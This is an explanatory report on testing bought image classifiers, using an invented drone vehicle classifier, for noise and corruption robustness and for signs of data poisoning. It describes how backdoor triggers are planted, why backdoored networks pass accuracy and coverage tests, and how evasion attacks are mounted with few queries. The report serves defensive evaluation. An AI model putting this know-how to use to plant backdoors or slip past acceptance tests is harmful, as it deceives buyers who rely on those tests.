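# Input-perturbation tests for data poisoning and adversarial vulnerability in deployed neural networks

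## What a sensitivity test measures and which attacks it looks for

An input-perturbation test measures a neural network's sensitivity, which is how much its outputs change when a tester alters its inputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights, whose values are learned from examples with known answers. The tester adds random noise to an input, or blurs, rotates or compresses it, then compares the network's output for the altered copy with its output for the original. Any change to an input before the network receives it is a perturbation, whether it is random, natural or chosen by an attacker.

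Many of these tests require no knowledge of how the supplier built the network, so they appeal to organisations that buy a model instead of training one. These buyers worry that somebody may later feed the model inputs designed to fool it, or may already have tampered with its training data. Perturbation tests are relevant to both risks, but the same result can suggest a higher risk of one and a lower risk of the other.

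### A drone classifier and its outputs

Suppose an agency buys a classifier that labels vehicles in drone images. The classifier and all figures about it are invented. It has ten classes, such as truck, bus and tank. Each input image is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, giving 150,528 numbers, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The classifier correctly labels 95% of clean (unaltered) images.

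For each image, the network's last layer produces ten scores called logits, one per class. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of class k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all ten classes, where z_k is the logit for class k. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

Suppose a model gives an image of a truck (invented figures again) a logit of 5.0 for truck, 3.0 for bus and 0 for each of the other eight classes. Softmax turns these into 84% for truck, 11% for bus and about 0.6% for each of the rest. The tester then adds some noise, which changes the truck and bus logits to 4.5 and 4.0 and their probabilities to 59% and 36%. The label is still "truck", so a tester who sees only labels would miss the shift towards a misclassification that the probabilities show.

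A large change in a logit can also be hard to see in the probabilities. If the truck logit falls by a third, from 15 to 10, and the others stay the same, the truck probability only falls from above 99.99% to about 99.9%. A sensitivity test therefore has to specify whether it measures logits, probabilities or labels, because two testers who measure different outputs of the same network can reach different conclusions about its sensitivity without either being wrong.

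The most common label-level measure is the flip rate, the share of inputs whose predicted label changes under a perturbation. Computing it requires only the predicted labels before and after the perturbation, so the agency could use it on unlabelled drone footage. Measuring accuracy under perturbation requires correct labels. A higher flip rate doesn't always mean lower accuracy, because some flips turn a wrong label into a right one.

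### Random, natural and chosen perturbations

To apply random noise, the tester adds a separate random number, usually drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, to each of the 150,528 input values. The standard deviation of that distribution, σ, is the noise level. At σ = 0.05, a typical value moves by about a twentieth of its full range. The method is popular largely because σ is its only setting and anyone can repeat it.

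Corruptions are changes to an image that occur without an attacker, such as blur, fog, compression and sensor noise. Except for sensor noise, they bear little resemblance to independent random changes to each pixel. Fog lightens neighbouring pixels together, and motion blur smears them along one direction. A network may perform well on noise and badly on fog, or the reverse, so test results for one cannot replace results for the other.

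An attacker searches for a perturbation that works instead of sampling perturbations at random. The result is an adversarial example, an input deliberately changed, often slightly, so that the network gets it wrong. An attacker who has the network's weights can calculate which small change to each pixel most raises the score of a wrong class. Random noise of the same overall size is very unlikely to match that pattern of changes.

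An attack differs from a corruption in intent, which the image alone may not reveal. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a commercial detector of phishing web pages. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had not used optimisation. They had cropped, masked or blurred their images, all of which a tester would classify as ordinary image transformations.

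### Evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack alters inputs at the time of use, usually to create adversarial examples, and leaves the model unchanged. An attacker without the weights can still mount one by sending queries and observing the outputs. If the model returns probabilities, the attacker can use them to estimate in which direction to change the pixels. If it returns only labels, the attacker can search along the boundary between two classes. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods of this sort typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The alteration can also be physical. Researchers have fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers and a face-recognition system with printed spectacle frames.

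It is less clear how often real attackers will go to this trouble. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories write that attacks from the academic literature may fail in real-world conditions, and that breaking into the surrounding computers is often more practical for an attacker who can reach them. This applies particularly to evasion attacks that use calculated inputs. It gives little reassurance about supply-chain tampering, which they treat as a real risk.

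Data poisoning is tampering with a model's training data to change its later behaviour. It has three main aims, and attacks with different aims leave very different traces.

Availability poisoning lowers a model's accuracy on all kinds of input until the model is useless. The crudest method is to mislabel training examples, though it may require mislabeling a great many. Vassilev and colleagues note that ordinary performance metrics usually reveal the damage. For example, if the contract promised 95% accuracy and the drone classifier arrived with 70% (both figures are invented), the buyer could reject it without a noise test.

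Targeted poisoning makes the model err on a few inputs that the attacker chose in advance, such as images of one particular vehicle. Other inputs are unaffected, so overall accuracy hardly changes. Attackers often use a clean-label attack, in which they subtly alter training images but leave every poisoned example correctly labeled, so a person checking labels by eye finds nothing wrong. A perturbation test is also unlikely to detect the poisoning unless the tester happens to try one of the chosen inputs or something close to it.

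Backdoor (or trojan) poisoning plants behaviour that appears only when an input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. Usually, the attacker adds the trigger to some training images and relabels them as the target class, the output the attacker wants for triggered inputs. The network learns its proper task but also learns to output the target class whenever the trigger is present. For example, an orange panel on a vehicle's roof might make the drone classifier answer "bus" whatever the vehicle is. The attacker has to alter the training data and later display the panel in the field, which gives a defender two chances to notice. Vassilev and colleagues identify backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the inputs in the field.

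A dishonest supplier can also change the training procedure or edit the weights directly. The resulting backdoor poses the same problem for a buyer who receives only the finished network.

### Why a backdoored model passes an accuracy test

The standard demonstration is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). *BadNets* models a buyer who outsources training, does not fully trust the trainer, and accepts the model only if it reaches a set accuracy on images the trainer has never had. This is a sensible acceptance test, and roughly what the agency would do with its drone classifier.

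The first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The trigger was a bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, which was always dark in ordinary images. In one version, the network was trained to answer with the next digit up whenever the trigger appeared. A network trained without the backdoor misread 0.50% of clean digits on average. The backdoored network misread 0.48%, so it looked slightly better on the buyer's test, yet it gave the attacker's chosen answer on more than 99% of triggered images.

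The second experiment used photographs of US traffic signs and triggers about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored networks were trained to read a stop sign with a trigger on it as a speed-limit sign.

| Network | Accuracy on clean signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | not applicable |
| Yellow square trigger | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb picture trigger | 87.1% | 94.2% |
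| Flower picture trigger | 90.2% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The backdoor survived in weakened form when they retrained the final layers of a backdoored US network on clean Swedish signs, as a customer might when adapting a downloaded model. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for one derived from a clean US network. When the trigger was present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the other network lost only two and a half points.

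The averages hide lower accuracy on the target class. The network with the bomb trigger classified 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs correctly, against 88.3% for the honest network. A buyer who also had the honest network and compared the two class by class might have questioned the difference, but one who only checked overall accuracy against a threshold would probably have accepted the backdoored network.

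Accuracy is an average over the tester's images, so it does not reflect the backdoor if none of them carries the trigger. Collecting another 10,000 clean images makes the estimate of clean accuracy more precise but provides no more information about the backdoor. The tester also cannot easily guess the trigger, because it may have any shape, colour, size or position.

More elaborate test measures do not obviously help. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) put a white-square trigger on 600 of the 60,000 MNIST training images. The resulting network scored 98.63% on clean digits and 10.38% on triggered ones, about what one would expect if it classified nearly every triggered digit as the target, 7. They then tried 14 coverage measures, adapted from software testing, which record how much of a network's internal machinery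 a set of test inputs exercises. Only five of the 14 rose as they mixed triggered images into the test set, and a buyer would not have triggered images to mix in.

### Why one robustness score will not do

High sensitivity is usually a sign that a classifier is vulnerable to evasion. If slight changes to an image greatly change the drone classifier's outputs, an attacker probably needs only a small change to flip the label.

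Unusually low sensitivity can be a sign of a backdoor. The attacker wants the orange panel to work in rain, from any angle and on any vehicle, so the network has to learn a link between the panel and "bus" that overrides everything else in the picture. If a tester lays other photographs over an image containing the panel, one at a time, the label may well stay "bus", whereas a clean image's label would change several times. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this insensitivity to detect backdoors, although an ordinary robustness scale would give it the highest score.

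Backdoored networks can be more or less sensitive than clean ones, depending on which images are perturbed. Gao and colleagues perturb images that already contain the trigger, which holds the label in place. Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020), in *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*, added noise to images without the trigger and found backdoored networks more sensitive than clean ones, because the noise drove predictions towards the target class. A sensitivity result therefore means little unless the tester reports which inputs were tested, how strong the perturbation was and which output changed.

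Averaging the flip rate over a test set makes a backdoor even harder to detect. Suppose that, at some noise level, the drone classifier has a flip rate of 10% on clean images, and that 20 images in a test set of 1,000 carry the trigger and never flip (invented figures). The overall flip rate is then 9.8%, so the only sign of the backdoor is a slightly better score.

Experiments also indicate that hardening a network against evasion can make it more vulnerable to backdoors. The usual method is adversarial training, in which the trainer repeatedly generates adversarial examples and trains the network to label them correctly. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu poisoned 5% of the training images with a small clean-label trigger and trained networks with and without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten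 classes, adversarial training raised accuracy under evasion attack from 0% to 48.9%, but it also raised the backdoor's success rate from 64.1% to 99.9%. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, the backdoor's success rate rose from 3.9% to 65.4%.

Weng and colleagues explain this by the features a hardened network learns. Adversarial training discourages reliance on faint pixel patterns and favours bold features that a person would also notice, such as a sticker that always accompanies one class. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer (2020) found the phenomenon interesting but the name "trade-off" confusing, and described the finding more narrowly, saying that hardened models rely on different features and so more readily pick up triggers that agree with the class label.

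The narrower version looks safer, because other experiments had the opposite result. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), a backdoor on MNIST succeeded every time after ordinary training and at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) reports that the outcome depends on which perturbations the trainer defends against and how large they are. Its journal version adds that the common choices protect only against certain trigger patterns. A later summary, *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), still makes the general observation, but says only that the two kinds of robustness may conflict.

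Resistance to evasion sometimes rises with resistance to backdoors and sometimes falls as it increases, so a single score that measures resistance to evasion cannot be used to infer resistance to backdoors.

Models that nobody poisoned can also have trigger-like weaknesses. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined five adversarially trained ImageNet networks. In those with lighter adversarial training, a search consistently found small patterns that worked as triggers more than 70% of the time. Heavy adversarial training removed that weakness but noticeably reduced accuracy, and resistance to adversarial examples did not reliably bring resistance to every trigger of this kind. Finding such a pattern in the drone classifier would therefore be a good reason to worry about using it, but only weak evidence that the supplier had poisoned it.

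### What the tester has to work with

Security researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, a black-box attacker can do little more than send queries, and grey-box attackers fall in between. The same scale applies to testers, who often know less than the attacker. For example, a dishonest supplier has had the weights, the data and the training code, while the agency testing the model may have only a sealed unit that outputs a label such as "truck".

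| What the tester has | Tests it permits |
|---|---|
| Predicted labels only | Accuracy and flip rates under noise and corruption; evasion attacks that search using labels |
| Probabilities | All of the above, plus changes in confidence, evasion attacks guided by scores, STRIP, and noise-response curves |
| Weights | All of the above, plus evasion attacks guided by gradients, reconstruction of likely triggers, inspection of internal activity, and formal proofs for smaller networks |
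| Training data | Searches for outlying or wrongly labelled examples; checks on where the data came from |
| A trusted reference model | Comparison of accuracy by class and of noise response with those of a model known to be clean |

Anyone who has a network's weights can run it to get the probabilities, and the probabilities give the labels. Training data and reference models are separate assets. An agency might have the full training set but not the weights. Some of the stronger searches of training data examine how a network represents each example internally, so to use them the agency would have to obtain or train a network.

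The reference model is the hardest to obtain. Gu and colleagues could report that their backdoored networks matched clean ones because they had trained the clean ones themselves, but a buyer who could do that might not need to buy a network. Some detectors are trained on examples of clean and poisoned networks to tell the two apart, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that this requires training thousands of networks first.

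Nearly every row also requires clean images whose origin the tester trusts. For the drone classifier, these should come from the agency's own flights, and the supplier should never have access to them. A supplier who has the test images can tune the model to them, which makes even the clean accuracy figure of little use.

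## Measuring performance under noise and input transformations

An agency that has its own clean images and can see at least the model's predicted labels can measure how quickly performance falls as image quality falls. The tester fixes a clean baseline, chooses perturbations that the sensor could encounter, sets severity levels, repeats the random draws and plots performance against severity. The steps are simple, but a careless choice at any of them can produce a precise figure that poorly predicts how the model would perform in the air.

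### Running the test

The baseline is the model's accuracy on clean images, recorded for each class. After that, only the perturbation should change. The software that resizes the images and any confidence threshold below which the system reports nothing should stay the same. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors that look for people in drone images. It set each detector's threshold once, on clean images, because a crew commits to one threshold before a mission. Retuning the threshold for each kind of weather would measure performance that a crew would not get in use. A fixed threshold can also exaggerate a failure, so the paper reported a second score that covers all thresholds. It is a preprint from two authors at a high school, but they have released the code and results for others to check.

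The perturbations tested should match the sensor and its surroundings. A small drone encounters motion blur, haze, low light and compression on its radio link, but snow only in some climates. Generic image filters can be a poor substitute for these conditions. To simulate dusk, Vinaykumar and Kamasani reduced the light reaching a modelled sensor and added noise that grew relative to the signal as the light fell. Adding noise with a fixed σ to a bright midday photograph would not test the same thing. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a slide deck from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), identifies the lack of tools for operationally realistic conditions as a key problem. It lists a Natural Robustness Toolkit that generates perturbations from models of the sensor.

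Severity levels should range from barely noticeable to somewhat worse than the system is likely to meet, and it helps to state them in physical units. Vinaykumar and Kamasani used three low-light levels, which correspond to losing 1.6, 2.9 and 4.5 stops of exposure. Each stop halves the light, so the hardest level leaves less than a twentieth of it. *REOBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that interpret overhead imagery, uses five levels of Gaussian (normally distributed) noise, from σ = 0.04 to σ = 0.08.

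Testing a perturbation at five evenly spaced levels may be enough. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how far JPEG compression moved a model's embedding, the list of numbers it uses to represent an image. Five evenly spaced compression settings captured nearly the full range of movement, while it took about 20 randomly chosen settings to do the same.

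Level 3 of one corruption may not be as hard as level 3 of another. *AVID* (2026), a benchmark of tiny aerial targets, explicitly avoids assuming that matching levels are equally hard. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's tests, simulated smoke and dust at the top level left images with almost the same contrast, but one detector still found 39% of the people in smoke and only 6% in dust.

Perturbations with a length in pixels need extra care, and blur results should be reported with both the image size and the target size. In the same experiments, the strongest motion blur was 100 pixels long in 4,000-pixel-wide images and 16 pixels long in 640-pixel-wide images, although most of the people were of similar size in pixels. The detectors found almost nobody in the large images and between 33% and 48% of people in the small ones.

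The tester should repeat each noise level with several random draws, because a single draw doesn't show how much the result depends on the noise. Saving the random seeds, the starting numbers from which software generates the noise, makes the test repeatable. Every model under comparison should receive the same draws. *Bridging Multimodal Fusion and Expert Routing via Spectral Reliability Descriptors* (2026) reuses the same seeds and scripts throughout so that any difference in results comes from the models.

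The tester plots accuracy against severity to produce a severity curve for each class and each operating condition, such as altitude or time of day, then draws a horizontal line at the lowest accuracy the agency would accept. The severity at which a curve crosses that line is usually more informative than the accuracy at any single severity level.

### Accuracy loss, flip rate, confidence and corruption error

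Accuracy loss is clean accuracy minus accuracy under the perturbation, in percentage points. The flip rate is the share of clean images x for which f(x′) ≠ f(x), where x′ is the perturbed copy of x and f gives the predicted label.

A prediction can only go from right to wrong if the predicted label changes, so accuracy loss can't exceed the flip rate on the same images. If, hypothetically, haze flips 4% of the drone classifier's predictions on unlabelled footage, accuracy there has fallen by at most four percentage points, whatever the vehicles really were.

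To measure the change in confidence, the tester takes the probability of the class that the model predicted on the clean image, subtracts that class's probability after the perturbation, and averages the differences over all images. In the earlier truck example, the probability fell 25 points, from 84% to 59%, without a flip. The measure works best for following one model across severity levels, because models differ in how closely their probabilities match their accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, left probabilities out of their measures for that reason.

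Hendrycks and Dietterich created ImageNet-C, the standard corruption benchmark for image classifiers. It applies 15 corruptions at five severity levels to the validation images of ImageNet. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression. Since fog is harder than a change in brightness, the benchmark divides each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early image network. If E(f, s, c) is the error rate of classifier f at severity s of corruption c, the corruption error is:

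CE(f, c) = [E(f, 1, c) + … + E(f, 5, c)] / [E(AlexNet, 1, c) + … + E(AlexNet, 5, c)]

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, scored 76.7%.

A model can have a good mCE simply because it makes few errors on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore calculated a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error from its error at every severity level before dividing. ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet, because corruption raised its error slightly more above its clean level, even though it still made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images.

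The agency could use its existing classifier as the reference instead of AlexNet. Suppose, with invented figures, that the new drone classifier has a clean error of 5% and errors of 8, 12, 16, 24 and 40% at five increasing levels of fog, while the old classifier has a clean error of 20% and errors of 22, 24, 26, 30 and 38%. The fog errors add up to 100 for the new classifier and 140 for the old one, so the corruption error is 71% and the new classifier looks better. If the clean error is subtracted at each level, the sums are 75 and 40, a ratio of 188%. The new classifier's error therefore rises nearly twice as much in fog, and in the thickest fog it is higher than the old classifier's.

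Hendrycks and Dietterich use "flip probability" for what this report calls the flip rate. Their own "flip rate" is that probability divided by AlexNet's. They measured flip probability on ImageNet-P, a companion set in which each image changes slightly over a sequence of more than 30 frames. When the images changed in scale, ResNet-18's label differed between consecutive frames 15.6% of the time.

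### A worked example with 2,000 images

Suppose the agency tests the drone classifier on 2,000 labelled images, 200 from each class, with noise at σ = 0.10. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Correct with noise | Wrong with noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on clean image | 1,660 | 240 | 1,900 |
| Wrong on clean image | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 1,680 | 320 | 2,000 |

Accuracy falls 11 points, from 95% to 84%. With noise, the classifier mislabels 240 images that it had labeled correctly and correctly labels 20 that it had mislabeled, so at least 260 labels change, a flip rate of 13%. The true rate could be as high as 17%, because some or all of the 80 images that it mislabeled both times may have moved from one wrong label to another.

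Another 2,000 images would give a slightly different loss. Because the same images appear in both conditions, the tester should use a paired interval. With b answers lost, c gained and n images in total, the standard error of the loss is:

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(260 − 24.2)/2,000, or about 0.77 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 11 ± 1.5 points. Wrongly treating the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of images would widen the interval to about ± 1.9 points.

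The formula assumes that the images are independent, and drone footage often violates this. Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so 2,000 frames from ten flights contain much less information than 2,000 separate photographs. In that case, a better method is to bootstrap by flight. The tester repeatedly draws a new sample of whole flights, rather than frames, with replacement, recalculates the loss each time, and takes the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. Repeated noise draws do not add images either, so with ten draws for each image, the tester should average the ten results before calculating the interval.

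The bootstrap can't measure uncertainty when a model never succeeds. At the hardest low-light level, none of Vinaykumar and Kamasani's three detectors found any of the 337 people in one dataset. Every resample also gives zero, so the interval runs from zero to zero, as they acknowledge. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit at 3/n, or about 0.9% here. The detectors might therefore find someone occasionally, but even a 0.9% detection rate would be far too low for a search team.

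Sample size also determines how small a difference the test can detect, and halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many images. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) used 273 images per class for 16 classes, at every level of every distortion, so that a 3% difference between two models would be statistically significant.

### Testing without correct labels

Labelling images is slow, and the right answer for footage from a real operation may be unknown. Metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, needs no labels because it compares the model's outputs on an original input and a transformed version of it. The tester picks a transformation whose effect on the right answer is known in advance, applies it and counts how often the model's outputs break the expected relation.

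Often a network f should give the same output after a transformation T of its input, so that f(T(x)) = f(x). A truck seen from directly above is still a truck after the image is rotated 90 degrees. Sometimes the output should change in a known way. If the tester shifts an image 20 pixels left, the boxes a detector draws around vehicles should also move 20 pixels left. Usman and colleagues tested a network that uses runway images to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. Mirroring the image should reverse the sign of both estimates, provided the camera sits on the aircraft's midline.

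The method's main difficulty, as that proviso shows, is that the tester has to be right about the relation. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) reports that turning images upside down harmed vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, more than 39 of 42 high-severity corruptions did. Some of that loss may be reasonable, because turning a street scene upside down can change the correct answer to a question about what is above what. An image taken from directly overhead has no natural top, so the same test would be fairer to the drone classifier.

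Consistency also does not guarantee accuracy. A classifier that labelled every image "bus" would pass every test in which the label should stay the same. A backdoored network would also pass on images where the trigger survives the transformation. Metamorphic tests can find faults using large amounts of unlabelled footage, but a low number of violations is weak evidence of accuracy without tests on some labelled images.

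With a few labels for calibration, the method can also estimate accuracy. Liu and colleagues measured the distance between the embeddings of an image's perturbed copies, which requires no labels. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as that distance grew. They fitted a line on half of their images and used it to predict accuracy on the other half with small errors. The agency could try this on the drone classifier if it had the weights, but it would have to refit the line for its own images and corruptions.

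### How current vision models perform

Large general-purpose models now perform fairly well under many standard corruptions. Liu and colleagues tested classifiers built on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images with captions, and DINO v2, a Meta model trained on images alone. The table gives some of their results on ImageNet, averaged over severity levels.

| Perturbation | Points lost by CLIP (68.4% clean) | Points lost by DINO v2 (86.6% clean) |
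|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| JPEG compression | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Frost | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Defocus blur | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Glass blur | 9.4 | 3.7 |

Liu and colleagues describe the models as generally non-robust, which seems harsh for noise and fairer for blur. Gaussian noise, the easiest perturbation to apply, was among the mildest, so testing with noise alone would have greatly underestimated the effect of an out-of-focus lens.

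The good scores may partly reflect training on similar images. Li and colleagues point out that web-scale training data already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so ImageNet-C no longer tests such models on anything new. Scores for the 58 models they tested had levelled off on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, but varied widely on six artificial distortions that rarely occur online, such as rebuilding a picture out of small tiles of other pictures. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) offers the same explanation for why vision-language models resist many common corruptions. Neither result gives much reassurance about the drone classifier, because the agency may never have seen its training data.

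How bad an image looks to a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. Saxena and colleagues tested 11 vision-language models under 133 image-corruption settings. On the more visual of their two question sets, severe darkening lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while the mildest level of glass blur lowered it by 8.1. The largest drops, up to 34 points, came from resampling and geometric distortion, which can also occur by accident when software resizes an image. Saxena and colleagues class a mild corruption as harmless if it lowers a model's accuracy by no more than one point. With 869 questions, that is about nine answers, a difference that chance alone could easily produce, so the large drops are better evidence than the count of harmless corruptions.

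Results for object detectors are less reassuring. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), the accuracy of four recent detectors fell steadily as image degradation became more severe. Vinaykumar and Kamasani found large differences between conditions. One detector found 89% of people in clear images and 86% in the heaviest simulated rain, but none at the hardest low-light level. When they ran it on 300 real night images from another dataset, it found 2 of 759 people. Darkness was probably only part of the cause, because those images showed city scenes and the detector had been trained on countryside scenes.

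An operator would not notice most of these failures. The detectors usually missed people altogether instead of drawing boxes in the wrong place, and when a detector misses everyone in a frame, its output looks the same as it would for an empty frame. A classifier like the agency's always gives a label, so it would give a wrong one instead, and an operator would see no difference between an incorrect "bus" label and a correct one.

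### The Lincoln Laboratory principles

In 2021 MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded US research centre, published evaluation principles for the Department of Defense. It had seen defence programmes neglect practices routine in machine learning, and it wanted an evaluator independent of the developer to apply them.

According to the principles, the test data should cover the targets, sensors and environments that the system may meet, in realistic proportions and sufficient numbers. The evaluator can keep the correct labels from the developer by running the delivered model privately, or by handing over unlabelled images and scoring the labels the developer returns. The laboratory also suggests asking developers to predict their score in advance, since a large gap between the prediction and the result is a sign of overfitting, where a model has learned the peculiarities of its training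 data.

Evaluators should then perturb the test data and plot error against the size of the perturbation. For a rotation, the size is the angle, and for changes to pixels it is often the Euclidean distance between the original and perturbed images. The laboratory recommends reporting results for both random perturbations and worst-case ones, which require an optimised attack. It also prefers changing the real scene to changing the recorded data where the budget allows. For the drone classifier, that would mean flying in haze as well as adding haze by computer.

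The last principle concerns shifted data, meaning images from a different source or situation, such as a new camera or a type of vehicle absent from training, and not just altered copies of the originals. The laboratory suggests plotting error against the distance between the old and new data, measured either by a statistic such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence or by a scale that experts design. Estimating that divergence directly for images with 150,528 values each would take far more data than an agency is likely to have, so an expert ranking from "similar" to "very different" is probably more practical. The accuracy requirement can be looser for data further from the original data.

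The laboratory consistently favours models that deteriorate gradually, even if they are slightly less accurate on clean data. Whether that is the right choice depends on how often conditions are bad. Suppose the drone classifier scores 95% on clean images and 84% at σ = 0.10, while an alternative scores 93% and 90% (invented figures). The alternative makes fewer errors overall only if more than a quarter of the images are that noisy. An agency that mostly flies on clear days might reasonably choose the first model, unless its most important flights are the noisy ones.

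### Common errors

The easiest mistake is testing at unrealistic severities. The σ = 0.10 in the worked example is above the highest level in *REOBench*. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, it moves a typical pixel value by about 25 steps. It is a reasonable stress test, but the agency shouldn't report the 11-point loss as what it expects in service. Standard benchmarks can also overstate the expected loss. In *Self-Aware Object Detection*, corruptions from robustness benchmarks generally hurt detectors more than distortions designed to resemble ordinary variations in image quality. Testing one corruption at a time understates the loss, since a real night flight may combine darkness, blur and compression.

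An average can hide a class that has almost stopped working. The following invented figures are consistent with the worked example.

| Noise level σ | All ten classes | Nine classes (each) | Weakest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 0.04 | 93% | 94% | 84% |
| 0.06 | 91% | 93% | 73% |
| 0.08 | 88% | 91% | 61% |
| 0.10 | 84% | 89% | 39% |

An operator looking for tanks can't rely on an overall accuracy of 84% if "tank" is the weakest class. Results for single classes are less precise because each class has only 200 images. The interval is about ± 4 points for each of the nine stronger classes and ± 7 for the weakest, so a loss of 56 points is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

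Preprocessing can weaken the noise before it reaches the network. Suppose a tester adds independent noise at σ = 0.10 to each pixel of an image 896 pixels wide, and the system then shrinks the image to 224 pixels wide by averaging 4 by 4 blocks. Averaging 16 independent values divides their standard deviation by four, so the network receives noise at σ = 0.025, although the tester reports 0.10. Clipping pixel values to between 0 and 1 also weakens noise in very dark or bright areas. At σ = 0.10, the noise on a black pixel keeps only about 58% of its intended standard deviation and makes the pixel slightly brighter on average.

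If the deployed system shrinks or filters its images, the test should include those steps, add the noise where the sensor would add it, and measure how much noise reaches the network. Small differences in processing also affect published scores. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved their corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so their noise test also tests mild compression. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have run ImageNet-C with slightly different processing, which makes small differences between published results hard to interpret.

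The last common error is to test a model on corruptions it was trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage this and ask researchers to say so if they do it. Such training can raise accuracy considerably. Li and colleagues trained a large model further on their own distortions to check that the distorted images were still recognisable. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on images cut into bent vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on images covered with stickers. They warn that the model probably learned shortcuts specific to the distortions.

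Vinaykumar and Kamasani's experiment is closer to what a supplier might do. They trained their three detectors further on the two milder low-light levels and tested them on the hardest, where none had previously found anyone. After the extra training, the best detector found 19% of people at that level. On the 300 real night images, however, it found 4 of 759 people, up from 2. An agency that has told its supplier which corruptions it will use should therefore also test with a few it has kept secret, and with some images degraded by real bad weather or darkness.

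## Estimating worst-case vulnerability from noise results

A network can correctly label thousands of noisy copies of an image and still mislabel it after a change too small to see. Either kind of perturbation causes an error only if it moves the image across the boundary between right and wrong labels. An attacker moves the image straight towards the boundary, while nearly all of the movement caused by random noise runs parallel to it. A tester who assumes something about the boundary's shape can use the error rate in noise to estimate how small a successful attack could be.

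### From an error rate to a distance

Each drone image is a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions, one for each input value. The size of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Let d be the length of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel a particular truck image.

Assume that the boundary is flat near this image. Only movement perpendicular to the boundary brings the image closer to it. Gaussian noise has the same standard deviation in every direction, so the part of it that points at the boundary is a single normally distributed number with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The noisy copy crosses the boundary when that number exceeds d, so:

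error rate = Φ(−d/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Solving for the distance gives d = −σΦ⁻¹(error rate), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

As an invented example, suppose the classifier mislabels 1% of noisy copies of the truck image at σ = 0.10. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is about 0.23 away. The typical length of the noise is σ√150,528, or about 38.8, because its squared length is a sum of 150,528 terms that average σ². The smallest successful attack is therefore about 167 times shorter than typical noise, even though the classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies correctly.

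*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the same example for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values. The distance is still 0.23, because the formula does not include the number of values, but the noise has a length of only 5.54. The gap between random and chosen perturbations therefore widens as images get larger.

A perturbation of length 0.23, spread evenly over the whole drone image, changes each value by about 0.15 of a step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Image files store only whole steps, so the attacker would have to round. If the boundary were equally sensitive to every value, changing 15% of them by one step each would be enough to cross it.

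Reducing the error rate increases the distance very slowly, as the formula shows for σ = 0.10:

| Error rate on noisy copies | Distance to nearest error | Noise length ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 303 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 167 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 126 |
| One in a million | 0.48 | 82 |

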